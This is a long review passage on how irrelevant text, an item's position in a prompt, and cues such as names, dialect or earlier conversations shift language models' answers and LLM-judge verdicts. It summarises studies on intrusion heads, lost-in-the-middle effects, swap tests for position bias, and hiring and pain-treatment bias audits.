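Kukreja and colleagues tested two repairs on harder tasks: two sets of arithmetic problems, questions that combine two Wikipedia passages, and questions about biomedical abstracts. The first repair takes the whole residual stream at the last position in a late layer and replaces it with the one from a run on the same prompt without the distractors. It recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy on average. They call it an oracle because it needs a copy of the prompt with the irrelevant text already removed, which a real system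 would lack. With that copy, the model could answer the clean prompt directly. The high figure is unsurprising, since in three of the four models the swap happens at layer 30 of 32, when the answer is nearly settled.

The second repair needs no clean run and stops about ten intrusion heads, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the context when the model produces each new token. Each head's remaining attention weights grow in proportion, so a head that gave the context 20% of its attention now multiplies its other weights by 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25. This mask recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average, but the results varied. Eight unneeded passages cut Llama's accuracy on the Wikipedia questions from 68% to 18%, and the mask raised it to 47%. With four passages, accuracy fell to 44% and the mask had no effect. The average also includes a 63% recovery on the biomedical questions, but a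 fuller comparison in the paper's appendix puts that recovery at 45%.

It is unclear why the mask works so well. When a short irrelevant sentence preceded factual questions like the one about Germany, masking ten heads raised the right answer's logit in Llama by only 0.009. That is under 1% of the drop the sentence caused, so the gains on the harder tasks may depend on something the simple example does not capture.

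Both repairs can also remove useful information. The oracle swap is safe only if the clean run keeps the helpful text. In a related test, the researchers replaced the attention outputs in the middle third of the layers with those from a run without any context. When the context had stated the answer, this removed 33% to 87% of the context's benefit. The mask does much less harm in that situation, lowering the right answer's probability by at most about 2%. But when a helpful sentence and an irrelevant one appeared together, as they often would in search results, masking the whole context made the right answer less likely in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. On the biomedical questions, one supposedly irrelevant abstract raised Pythia's accuracy from 62% to 66%, and the mask lowered it to 57%.

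The full circuit analysis covers only these five models, the largest of which has about 8 billion parameters. The oracle swap also worked on models of around 70 billion parameters, but the researchers did not trace the pathway in them.

The pathway also concerns neutral sentences that suggest no answer, so it does not by itself explain the effects of a person's race or an earlier conversation. An applicant's name is part of the case, and a model may have learned to associate it with particular outcomes. These associations might reach a hiring decision through similar copying heads, but Kukreja and colleagues did not test this. A user's earlier opinion often suggests an answer, so it is more like the false claim about Munich than the remark about computers.

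### Unrelated text beside a picture

For yes-or-no questions, a simple formula describes much of the effect. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, showed four models pictures with questions such as whether an object was present, then added an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". If m₀ is the margin without the sentence and m₁ the margin with it, then

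m₁ ≈ a·m₀ + b.

The slope a was usually below one, so the sentence weakened the model's original preference. The intercept b moved every answer in the same direction. For the model LLaVA-1.5-7B on one set of questions, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05 when the sentence came after the question, with a note that it was possibly related to the image. Converted into probabilities, the formula gives:

| Probability of "yes" without the sentence | With the sentence |
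|---|---|
| 5% | 6% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 80% | 43% |
| 95% | 64% |
| 99% | 82% |

A "yes" therefore stays "yes" only if the model originally gave it a probability above about 87%. The observed flips fit this pattern, affecting 42% of the answers with the smallest margins and 0.1% of those with the largest. The formula is less accurate for Qwen2-VL-7B, explaining only 42% of the variation in margins on one benchmark.

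The shift toward "no" depends on the wording of the answers and does not come from greater scepticism about what is in the picture. When Wang and colleagues asked for "true" or "false" instead, the same kind of text raised LLaVA's share of "true" answers from 44% to 87%.

Much of the effect also came from the note that introduced the sentence. The note alone flipped 13.5% of answers, compared with 16.5% when the sentence followed. This is a problem for the researchers' suggested explanation, which is again dilution. Under this explanation, if the original input keeps a share λ of the attention, the margin shrinks to about λ times its old size, plus a contribution from the new text. Longer text should then take more attention and lower the slope. But when they compared lengths with the text placed before the question, the slope rose slightly, from 0.70 for short text to 0.74 for long text.

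### Shorter reasoning

Unrelated text can also make a model stop checking its work sooner. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five reasoning models 400 olympiad mathematics problems, once alone and once after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays:

| Model | Reasoning tokens, alone | After Shakespeare | Accuracy, alone (%) | After Shakespeare (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
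| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 | 16,415 | 74.5 | 67.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 | 6,252 | 72.7 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 | 11,876 | 73.8 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 23,090 | 19,879 | 82.8 | 80.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 | 23,380 | 74.8 | 70.8 |

The largest cut in reasoning, 74%, came when Gemini answered graduate-level science questions after an unrelated earlier exchange. Its accuracy fell by less than one point, so much of the missing reasoning was probably unnecessary. The losses on the mathematics problems were concentrated on medium and hard problems in the two models the researchers examined more closely. GPT-5.4, however, wrote slightly more reasoning when Zhang and colleagues added made-up words.

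The models did not appear confused by the plays. Qwen3-32B occasionally mentioned them in its reasoning, called them irrelevant and moved on. With the plays in its context, it reached a first candidate answer only 12% sooner, but its reasoning after that point, where it would normally double-check, was 36% shorter.

A second experiment shows that the context itself causes the early stop. The researchers took reasoning that was almost finished, deleted the last 64 tokens and let Qwen3-32B continue. With no added text, the model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases. With 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays in the context window, it did so in 46%, although the reasoning up to that point was identical. It also rated the same partial solutions as more certain when the plays were present.

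The effect may come more from the amount of text than from its irrelevance. Mathematical lemmas and proofs shortened reasoning and lowered accuracy about as much as the plays did, though the researchers did not check whether any of the lemmas were useful for the problems.

Making the models reason longer recovered only part of the lost accuracy. At the end of Gemma's reasoning, the researchers added an instruction to check everything again. Its accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with Shakespeare's plays still in the context window, and to 71.8% with the plays removed. They also trained a small OLMo model on examples containing irrelevant text. Its reasoning was then almost as long with the plays as without them, but its accuracy on an easier set of mathematics problems still fell from 96.1% to 93.8%. Rodionov and colleagues did not trace the effect to particular heads or layers, so it is unknown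 whether the intrusion pathway contributes to it.

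## Does the place of an item in the prompt change how it is judged?

The order of a prompt can change a model's answer in two ways, even when the prompt contains no irrelevant text. The model may use evidence less well in some parts of the context window than in others, so that a missed payment counts for less on page 15 of a loan file than on page 1. It may also prefer one option over others because of its place in a list or its label, such as "A". Researchers often call both effects position bias, but here the term means only the preference among options. Recent models are much better at finding a single fact wherever it appears, but many models still favor options because of their place in the list.

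### Evidence in the middle

The best-known evidence for the first effect comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and gave models 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages with each. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and the researchers varied its position. Accuracy was highest when that passage came first or last, and lower when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when given only the right passage, and 56.1% when given no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the worst position, it did worse than with no passages.

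Models have become much better at simple lookup since then. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) describes Gemini 1.5 and 2.5 as nearly perfect at finding one planted fact, even in the longest inputs they accept. Position can still matter in tasks that require more than lookup. In *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which tests how well models use a long history with one user, accuracy often dropped when the relevant evidence was in the middle of that history.

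Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school arithmetic problem in the middle or at the end of a long prompt. The surrounding text mattered as much as the position. When the prompt contained 64,000 tokens of other problems with worked solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of problems at the end and 8% in the middle. When the surrounding text was ordinary prose, it scored 2 points higher in the middle than at the end. Three of four newer models (GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6) had middle and end scores within 6 points of each other when the surrounding problems were solved. But when those problems had no solutions, all four newer models scored 16 to 56 points lower in the middle, depending on the model and the prompt length. Each score is based on only 50 problems, so it can be off by up to 14 points.

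That last result may not be about position. Across the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers matched the answer to a neighbouring problem when the problem was in the middle of the prompt, compared with 22% when it was at the end. The models had often solved the wrong problem, an easy mistake in a prompt full of unanswered ones, and the researchers acknowledge that their data can't fully separate this explanation from an effect of position. Repeating the problem at the end brought all nine models within 4 points of their usual end-of-prompt accuracy, at least at 8,000 tokens.

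Evidence is usually more effective at the end of a prompt than at the beginning. *Mixing Matters* (2026) compared several families of models on sets of ten documents and found an advantage for evidence at the end in all of them, while the effect of placing it at the beginning varied. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) also describes the end as usually the stronger position in large models. This pattern fits poorly with the best-known theory, which predicts an advantage for the beginning.

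### Why the start of an input gets extra weight

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from MIT, offers a theory of position bias based on the causal mask, the rule that lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Under this rule, the earlier a token appears, the more tokens can draw on it, and each additional layer compounds this advantage.

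Take three tokens that divide their attention equally among everything they can see. After one layer, the third position holds an equal mixture of all three. In the second layer it again takes a third from each position, but by now half of what the second position holds came from the first token, and so did a third of what the third position holds. The first token's share is therefore

1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 11/18, or 61%.

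The middle column of this table continues the calculation. In the right-hand column, each layer keeps half of what a position already held and takes the other half from attention.

| Layers | Shares of first, second and third token, attention only | The same, with half kept at each layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 17%, 17%, 67% |
| 2 | 61%, 28%, 11% | 32%, 24%, 44% |
| 3 | 79%, 18%, 4% | 45%, 25%, 30% |

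Wu and colleagues prove that with attention alone, and mild assumptions about the weights, the first token's share of the influence approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the text is about. Positional encodings, which encode the distance between tokens, counter this by favouring nearby text. In one simple type, attention is multiplied by e^(−m) for each token of distance. The strongest influence then comes from about t/(e^m − 1) tokens back, where t is the number of layers. This peak moves toward the end of the input as m increases and toward the start as layers are added.

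Training data also had a large effect in the paper's experiments, although MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models* presented the work as the discovery of the root cause. The researchers trained small networks to look up one of eight labelled items. When the right item was equally likely to be in any position, deeper networks favoured the start more strongly, but there was no U-shape. The U-shape appeared when the right item in the training data was always first or last.

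The proof also leaves out the residual stream, which carries a position's existing content past each layer. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, includes it and finds a second bias, toward the last token. The right-hand column of the table shows this on a small scale, with the middle token weakest after two or three layers. Chowdhury found the same U-shape in a 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights, before any training. Chowdhury measured how strongly each token influences the output, not whether the model answers correctly, and does not claim that training can't overcome the pattern.

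### Options chosen for their place

A model can favor an item for its place even among three pictures shown side by side, where difficulty finding the item can't explain the preference. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) had models pick the best of three or four generated images for each of 300 requests, with the images shown in three different orders. People had already rated how well each image fitted its request, from 0 to 1. Qwen3-VL-4B picked the first image in 48.8% of calls, compared with the 27.8% expected if place had no effect. Its choice changed with the order on 59.7% of the requests, even with random sampling off. For a request about a Chilean family lunch, it picked the first image every time, so the user would have received an image rated 0.00, 0.50 or 0.83 depending only on the order.

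A preference for the letter "A" could have produced the same numbers, so Seo replaced the letters with two-character codes unrelated to the order. The first image's share rose slightly, to 51.8%, which shows that the preference was for the image's position rather than its label.

Position bias can have a larger effect in longer lists. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave models between 5 and 640 candidate answers, one of them correct. On a medical diagnosis task, GPT-5.4 was right 98.5% of the time with 5 candidates, 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640. Longer lists are also harder for reasons unrelated to order, so these figures alone don't measure position bias. The better evidence is that, with 160 candidates, three open models made between 46% and 81% of their choices from the first fifth of the list, although the right answers were spread evenly. The models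 still favored early candidates when the researchers numbered the list backwards.

Length alone doesn't explain the errors either. Phi-4-mini's score on the diagnosis task fell from 85.0% to 9.0% as the list grew from 5 to 160 candidates, while adding up to 7,520 tokens of filler lowered it by at most 5.5 points. Attention also doesn't predict the choices in any simple way. On another task, Phi-4-mini attended more to the later candidates but still mostly chose early ones. The MIT analysis may explain why a model uses some text more than other text, but it doesn't yet explain which option the model picks.

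Some models more often choose the item shown second. *BayesJudge* (2026) had LLM judges compare pairs of summaries in both orders. When Claude Haiku 4.5's two verdicts conflicted, it had chosen the summary shown second both times in 794 cases and the one shown first both times in one case. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had far fewer conflicts, and they split 68 to 38. Because position bias varies between judges, developers have to measure it for each one and can't correct for it with one fixed adjustment.

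### The swap test on 100 pairs

The usual way to measure it is to judge every pair twice, once in each order. Suppose a judge compares answers from two chatbots, X and Y, to 100 questions, and has to name a winner each time. That makes 200 verdicts. If the judge names X both times, or Y both times, the verdict followed the content. If it names the first answer both times, or the second both times, the verdict followed the place. Here are three invented judges:

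| Judge | X both times | Y both times | First place both times | Second place both times | X's share of all verdicts | First place's share of all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 72 | 18 | 5 | 5 | 77% | 50% |
| First-place habit | 8 | 2 | 88 | 2 | 53% | 93% |
| Mixed habit | 8 | 2 | 45 | 45 | 53% | 50% |

All three prefer X in 80% of the pairs that they decide by content. But a pair decided by place gives one verdict to X and one to Y, which pulls the average toward a draw. If s is the share of pairs decided by place, and c is X's share of the rest, then

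X's share of all verdicts = (1 − s) × c + s/2.

For the judge with the first-place habit, that is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.45 = 0.53. Someone who saw only this number would think the judge was impartial between the chatbots, when it barely compared them. The judge with the mixed habit also passes a check on how often it picks the first place, because it favors the first place on some questions and the second on others.

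Real judges come close to these extremes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 judges in *OSCAR* and found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first answer in more than 99% of its verdicts on swapped pairs. Seo's larger image judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, is a milder example of the mixed case. It picked the first image in 27.3% of calls, almost exactly the neutral rate, but reordering the images changed its choice on 43% of requests.

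The most informative real data come from a dispute over whether models favour model-written text. Laurito and colleagues (2025) gave language models two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, and reported that the models preferred the model-written one more often than people did. They called this "AI-AI bias". Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reconstructed their results from the published counts. In the 27 runs that recorded whether the model chose the first or second description, order decided the choice for 8% to 84% of items, depending on the run, with a median of 40%.

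A model's habit of choosing by position could create a false finding. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over human ones 63% of the time, about 20 points less often than it chose other models' descriptions, which looked like a bias against its own writing. But order had decided 72% of the items with its own text and only 26% of the others. Among items decided by content, it chose its own text 83% of the time, and the gap disappeared. The original finding that models favor model-written text still holds. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones in 77% to 95% of verdicts, while human judges did so in 36%. Since every pair appeared in both orders, choosing by position could only have pulled those figures toward 50%.

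A swap test also picks up sampling noise. Even a judge that ignores order will contradict itself on some pairs, though on no more than half of them on average. Noise alone therefore can't explain a run in which order decided 84% of the items, but it could explain much of a figure like 40%. Running the same order twice would show how often the judge contradicts itself by chance. If the judge favors one place over the other, that is further evidence of a real order effect, and in 18 of Żatuchin's 27 runs the model-written text did significantly better in one place than in the other.

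*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) illustrates why the effect of position is hard to measure without matched swaps. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each judged 29 pairs of answers 50 times, with the order randomised on every run. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the majority verdict for that pair. "A" won the majority on 72% of the pairs with GPT-4o-mini and 59% with GPT-4.1-mini, and Yagubyan reads the 72% as a preference for the first place. But the paper uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for one fixed answer with its own average score. If "A" means the fixed answer, the 72% may reflect a preference for its content. The 13.6% also combines the effect of order with sampling noise.

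### Studies that found almost no effect

*CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026) reports negligible order effects in 17 models. For each of 2,182 everyday dilemmas, the models chose among ten pieces of advice, each written to reflect the values of a different region of the world. The researchers rotated the options so that each appeared equally often in each place. The effect of place, measured with Cramér's V, was between 0.05 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete effect).

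The effect described as "negligible" is small but present. When models chose the Confucian Asian option, it was listed first 15.6% of the time, compared with the 10% expected if position had no effect. For the Eastern European option, a V of 0.088 over 2,086 choices corresponds to a chi-squared statistic of about 144, compared with about 9 expected by chance. The analysis also pools all 17 models, so a model that prefers early places can cancel out one that prefers late places.

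*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) found a similarly small effect when judges ranked five answers. An answer's chance of being ranked first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position, compared with 20% if position had no effect. This result and gpt-oss-20B's low flip rate when researchers swapped options A and B make it unlikely that every model strongly favors certain positions on every task. But these results are also averages, so they don't show that a particular judge is free of position bias.

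### What can be done about order

A prompt that holds two options has to put one of them first. Scoring each option in a separate prompt comes closest to removing order. Seo tested a simple program that does this for images. Its picks had an average human rating of 0.799, compared with 0.730 for random choice, 0.770 for Qwen3-VL-4B and about 0.83 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Separate scoring did better than the 4B model, which had a strong position bias, but worse than the 8B model, which could compare the images directly. It still doesn't remove order completely, because a grading scale has to list its scores in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studies position bias in that setting and rotates the scores to counter it.

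Randomising the order requires no extra model calls. Over many cases, it stops either side from gaining an advantage, which is enough for comparing two chatbots. But it doesn't remove the effect of position from an individual case, so an applicant whose file lands in the worse place is still worse off.

Averaging a judgment over different orders takes at least two calls for a pair of options. Ten options have 3,628,800 possible orders, so researchers usually settle for ten rotations that put each option in each place once. Seo's 4B judge improved from 0.770 to 0.795 when the final decision was the majority choice over three orders, but the time per decision rose from 3.5 to 10.6 seconds. Lin and colleagues collected the winners from several shuffled lists of 160 candidates and had Llama-3.1-8B choose among them. They report that accuracy rose from 57.5% to 76.5%, with an average of 5.76 calls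 per question. They also report 54.4% elsewhere in the paper for what appears to be the same method, model and task, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

*OSCAR* shows that averaging over both orders removes the direction of the bias but leaves the judge less responsive to quality. Let D be the chance that the judge picks the first of two equally good answers, minus the chance that it picks the second. When answers are close in quality, averaging multiplies the judge's apparent sensitivity by about 1 − D². A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time has D = 0.8, so it keeps about 36% of its sensitivity. Suppose this judge would prefer the better of two answers 73% of the time if it had no position bias. With the bias, it prefers that answer 96% of the time when it comes first and 23% when it comes second, for an average of 60%.

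Rankings that give more weight to sensitive judges can discard a good judge because it favors items in a certain position. Liu, Liu and colleagues instead estimate each judge's position bias and quality judgments together, which requires a record of the order in which the items were shown. On one well-known set of comparisons, their method moved GPT-4 ahead of claude-v1 into first place, which agrees with human votes.

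*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses a stricter rule that counts a win only if the same item wins in both orders and treats every other result as a tie. This rule avoids naming a winner when the judge has no stable preference. That matters in hiring too, where one résumé audit found that forcing a choice produced results that looked like discrimination. But someone else would still have to settle the ties, and the hypothetical judge that habitually picks the first item would return 90 of them in 100 pairs.

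Whether it makes sense to abstain when a judge's choices change with the order depends on the judge. Seo's 4B judge made the same choice in all three orders on 121 of the 300 requests, and on those it beat random choice by 0.141. On the other 179, its original choices were slightly worse than random, so abstaining lost nothing. The 8B judge still beat random choice by 0.068 on the requests where its choices disagreed, so abstaining on them would have discarded mostly good decisions.

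Researchers are also looking for a way to avoid the second call. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) trained a simple classifier on a judge's internal activations as it processed a pair in one order, to predict whether the verdict would change in the other. For all four judges tested, the classifier beat predictions made without the activations. Operators could then make a second call only for pairs whose verdicts seem likely to change, if they can read the judge's activations.

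## Do cues about a person's race, gender or background change how a model treats them?

Unlike a candidate's place in a list, a name or dialect gives information about the candidate, and it can keep them from getting a job. In the most careful recent audits, changing a name or stated race had very little effect on current models' average judgments, and the small gaps mostly favored minorities. Models also respond to dialect, the topic of an earlier conversation and the prestige of a university, and these cues are more harmful. An audit that relies on one kind of cue can also get the direction of a bias wrong.

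### The person judged and the person asking

A cue can describe the person being judged or the user asking the question. A recruiter who pastes in an application gives the model the applicant's name, while someone who asks what salary to request may reveal their own background through a stored first name, their dialect or an earlier conversation. Giving users different answers isn't always a fault, because developers want models to adapt to their users, and medical advice may rightly depend on sex. Audits of user cues therefore need questions with the same right answer for everyone, such as whether an employer in New Hampshire is breaking the law by not paying overtime.

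Researchers test both kinds of cue with counterfactual pairs and compare the average outcomes for each group. This can reveal an influence that does not appear in the model's written reasoning.

Many later audits borrow from a test by Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They had a language model write 70 scenarios requiring a yes-or-no decision about a person, from approving a mortgage to going on a date. Filling in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races gave 9,450 questions. For each group, they estimated how much the log-odds of a "yes" differed, on average, from those for a 60-year-old white man.

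An early test found that Claude 2.0 favored women, non-binary people and non-white people, and disfavored people over 60. The favoritism was much weaker when names signalled race and gender, and for Black people it was no longer statistically significant.

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination* treats "yes" as the good outcome in all 70 scenarios, but *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies two where "no" is better for the person, blocking a telemarketer's calls and suspending someone's account. The second paper excludes five scenarios in all and notes that human raters saw only 29 of the 70. Two reversed questions would make the overall pattern slightly less clear, but they are very unlikely to have produced it.

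### Hiring: did the bias change direction?

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of profiles for real entry-level job postings. The profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a Black-sounding name and the other a White-sounding name. The model output yes or no to a phone interview.

| Model | Released | "Yes" rate for White-sounding names minus rate for Black-sounding names (points) |
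|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (within chance) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (within chance) |

GPT-3.5's gap was larger than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among employers at 108 large American companies. None of the 13 later models significantly favored White-sounding names. GPT-3.5 was also the only model that clearly favored men. Ten of the 12 other models tested on gender favored women, and Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap, at 5.8 points.

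Llama-3.1-8B gave the two profiles different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Its net gap of 3 points means that about 2,180 of those pairs favored the Black-sounding name and about 1,460 favored the White-sounding one. Some of these differences may be noise, but individual names probably affected more applicants than the average gap suggests.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal they describe between model generations came from changes in the training that aligns models with human preferences. That is plausible, but their older generation consists of a single model, GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 2.0 came out in the same year and already favored non-white people, so the developer may matter as much as the release date.

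Earlier studies conflict in the same way. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists four audits that scored candidates one at a time and found bias against women or minorities. At least three of them tested GPT-3.5, and two tested no other model. But two other audits of overlapping sets of models reached opposite conclusions on similar tasks, so the choice of model can't fully explain the conflict. Results conflicted even within one audit, where models preferred women when choosing among candidates but gave women lower salaries than equally qualified men when setting pay one person at a time.

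### Rating one person, ranking several

Lukk argues that the format of the question causes much of this disagreement. The benchmark consists of 600 invented appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. Across 14 models, minority claimants did better than White ones when models rated each appeal separately, but some minority groups did worse when models ranked appeals side by side. When models divided $10,000 among appeals that were identical except for the names, they mostly split it equally. Varying the appeals, so that the prompt looked less like a test, increased the racial gap from $36 to $121. Even so, whether claimants had caused their own hardship, for example by drinking, had an effect several times to about ten times as large as that of the name.

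Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They specified their main test before collecting data. The five models were Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. Each model rated files from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. Because models give identical files tied ranks, the informative rankings were those that mixed files of different quality. Across these rankings, each race appeared equally often at every quality level and in every position.

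The plan contained 36 comparisons, four for each combination of three domains and three formats: Black, Hispanic and Asian people were each compared with White people, and women with men. None was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, 36 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about two false positives even if names had no effect.

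A null result means little if the test couldn't have found a bias, so the researchers planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably detect gaps of 0.05 or 0.10. For hiring, they collected enough extra rankings to show that any penalty for Black applicants is at most about 0.05 of a rank, which is smaller than the largest ranking penalty in *FairFund-Bench*. Their lending and triage data are too imprecise to rule out a penalty of that size.

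The ratings are consistent with a small advantage for Black-named job applicants, who scored 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, about half the gap that Lukk found. Turning on reasoning in two of the models nearly removed this gap, though that test was exploratory. Being listed first raised an applicant by 0.11 of a rank, roughly twice the largest effect for any group, but the difference between those two effects could be due to chance.

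The failed reversal doesn't fully refute the argument about format, because Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, while *FairFund-Bench* required a ranked order. A model that has to rank two equal candidates must use something to separate them, and this may explain part of the original ranking penalty.

An error in the arithmetic can also create a bias. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, gave models matched files under six kinds of name, combining three racial groups with two genders. In an early draft, they compared the spread between the highest and lowest of the six scores with the difference between two runs of the same prompt. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, and they took this for substantial bias. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are further apart than two random numbers are. If scores vary normally with standard deviation σ, then

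expected gap between two scores = 1.13σ,

expected spread of six scores = 2.53σ.

Chance alone therefore gives a ratio of about 2.25. After correcting the comparison, Morla and colleagues still found that white male names scored lowest in four hiring tests. The effect was small but consistent, at 0.16 to 0.31 of the standard deviation between repeated calls. Three of their four models came from one company.

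### Pain treatment

American emergency departments have given opioids for pain to White patients more often than to others, and an early audit found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 also recommended different pain treatment depending on race and gender. In November 2026, Young and Matthews tested 17 newer models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families, among others, in 24 configurations. The models judged 50 cases written by a clinical expert and six that the researchers had drafted with an AI model. Each case appeared with patients of four races and two sexes, which were either stated or suggested by a name.

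None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man was significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Without correction, 25 were significant at the 5% level. Chance would produce about 69 if the tests were independent, which they were not. On the expert's cases, no group's average pain rating differed from the White man's by more than 0.17 points on a ten-point scale. Six differences passed a less strict correction within a single configuration, all favoring Black patients and all with prompts that stated race outright.

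The choice of model affected the recommendation much more. For the same White man, one copy of Gemma 3 12B recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of responses, and a small Llama model did so in 93%. Another copy of Gemma 3 12B, running on a commercial service at higher numerical precision, recommended it in 31%. The two Gemma copies also used different software and prompt formats, so precision may not explain the difference between them.

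The pilot study shows how an audit can find no bias because the model makes no judgment. When a case included the patient's own pain rating, models repeated that number in 61% to 100% of responses. Young and Matthews removed the ratings from the main study, but the small Llama model still gave each of the six drafted cases a single rating, whoever the patient was.

### One group, several cues

In the pain study, Gemma seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than that of White men. Much of this difference came from one name, Greg Baker. Gemma rated other groups' pain 0.13 points higher than his, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. An audit with Greg Baker as its only White man might have reported a bias in favor of minorities. Names can suggest age, class and region as well as race, so audits need several names for each group.

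Different types of cue disagree more seriously. Tonneau and colleagues tested three models on three kinds of advice, giving nine combinations. In eight of them, Black users got higher outcomes than White users with at least one cue and lower outcomes with another, both by margins larger than chance. The same was true for gender in eight of the nine. If the direction found with most cues is taken as correct, an audit with a single cue would get the direction wrong 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender. But the majority isn't necessarily right, because for people who write in a dialect, the result for dialect is the one that matters.

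Part of the explanation is that models often fail to connect a cue with a group. The researchers asked the models to guess the user's race from prompts that were meant to signal a Black user:

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B guessed "Black" | GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| First name (three lists) | 4.7% to 11.2% | 8.6% to 35.6% |
| African American dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
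| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

When a test based on names finds no effect, the model may treat both groups alike, or it may not have picked up the difference between them. For salary questions, the race that GPT-5.2 guessed predicted its advice better than the race the researchers meant to signal. It advised users it guessed were Black to ask for about $1,240 more than users it guessed were White.

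But a model can treat members of a group differently without identifying the group. OLMo 2 never guessed "Black" from dialect, but its answers to dialect prompts differed from its answers to standard English by 4% to 8%, depending on the task. Sentence length and word choice probably explain part of this, since a text's reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations. The dialect test also has no White dialect for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of race from the effect of rewriting a sentence, though the cause may matter little to the person asking.

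### Conversation topics as proxies

The topics a user discussed earlier can also act as a proxy for their background. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) placed real conversations by people of known background before questions about salary, benefits, health, law and politics. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the two most different groups was $342 on average and $883 at most. On the other questions, the most different groups received different answers to at most two out of 50. But recommended salaries differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations.

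The topic of the conversation predicted the advice much better than the user's background did. The researchers also asked a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, to infer seven traits from the conversations. For gender and English proficiency, it did better than always guessing the most common group, but for the other five traits it did not.

A topic can still produce a gap between groups. Suppose that an earlier conversation about job hunting raises the recommended salary by $2,000, and that 60% of one group and 45% of another have had such a conversation. The average recommendations then differ by

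(0.60 − 0.45) × $2,000 = $300,

although the model knows nothing about either group. Removing names and stated race would leave this gap untouched. Most of the unfairness in this example also falls within the groups, on everyone who happened to talk about something else.

### Stated identity and identity the model must work out

Another problem with tests that state race outright is that doing so may prompt models to behave more carefully. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, tried to isolate this effect with 100 everyday moral dilemmas. In one version, the prompt listed the race and gender of four people. In another, models had to work out the same facts from a logic puzzle, with clues such as "A is not a woman" and "Exactly 2 people are Asian". The models then chose between two options, one of which was better for the person described.

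The researchers compared these choices with the choice each model made when it had no demographic information. When models got puzzles instead of stated labels, switches away from the option that helped the person rose by 4.4 percentage points, while switches toward it rose by only 0.9 points. The shift remained when the researchers counted only correctly solved puzzles, so misunderstanding the puzzles doesn't explain it. For women, 11 of 13 models shifted in the harmful direction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash shifted modestly, while GPT-4o and two others shifted the opposite way.

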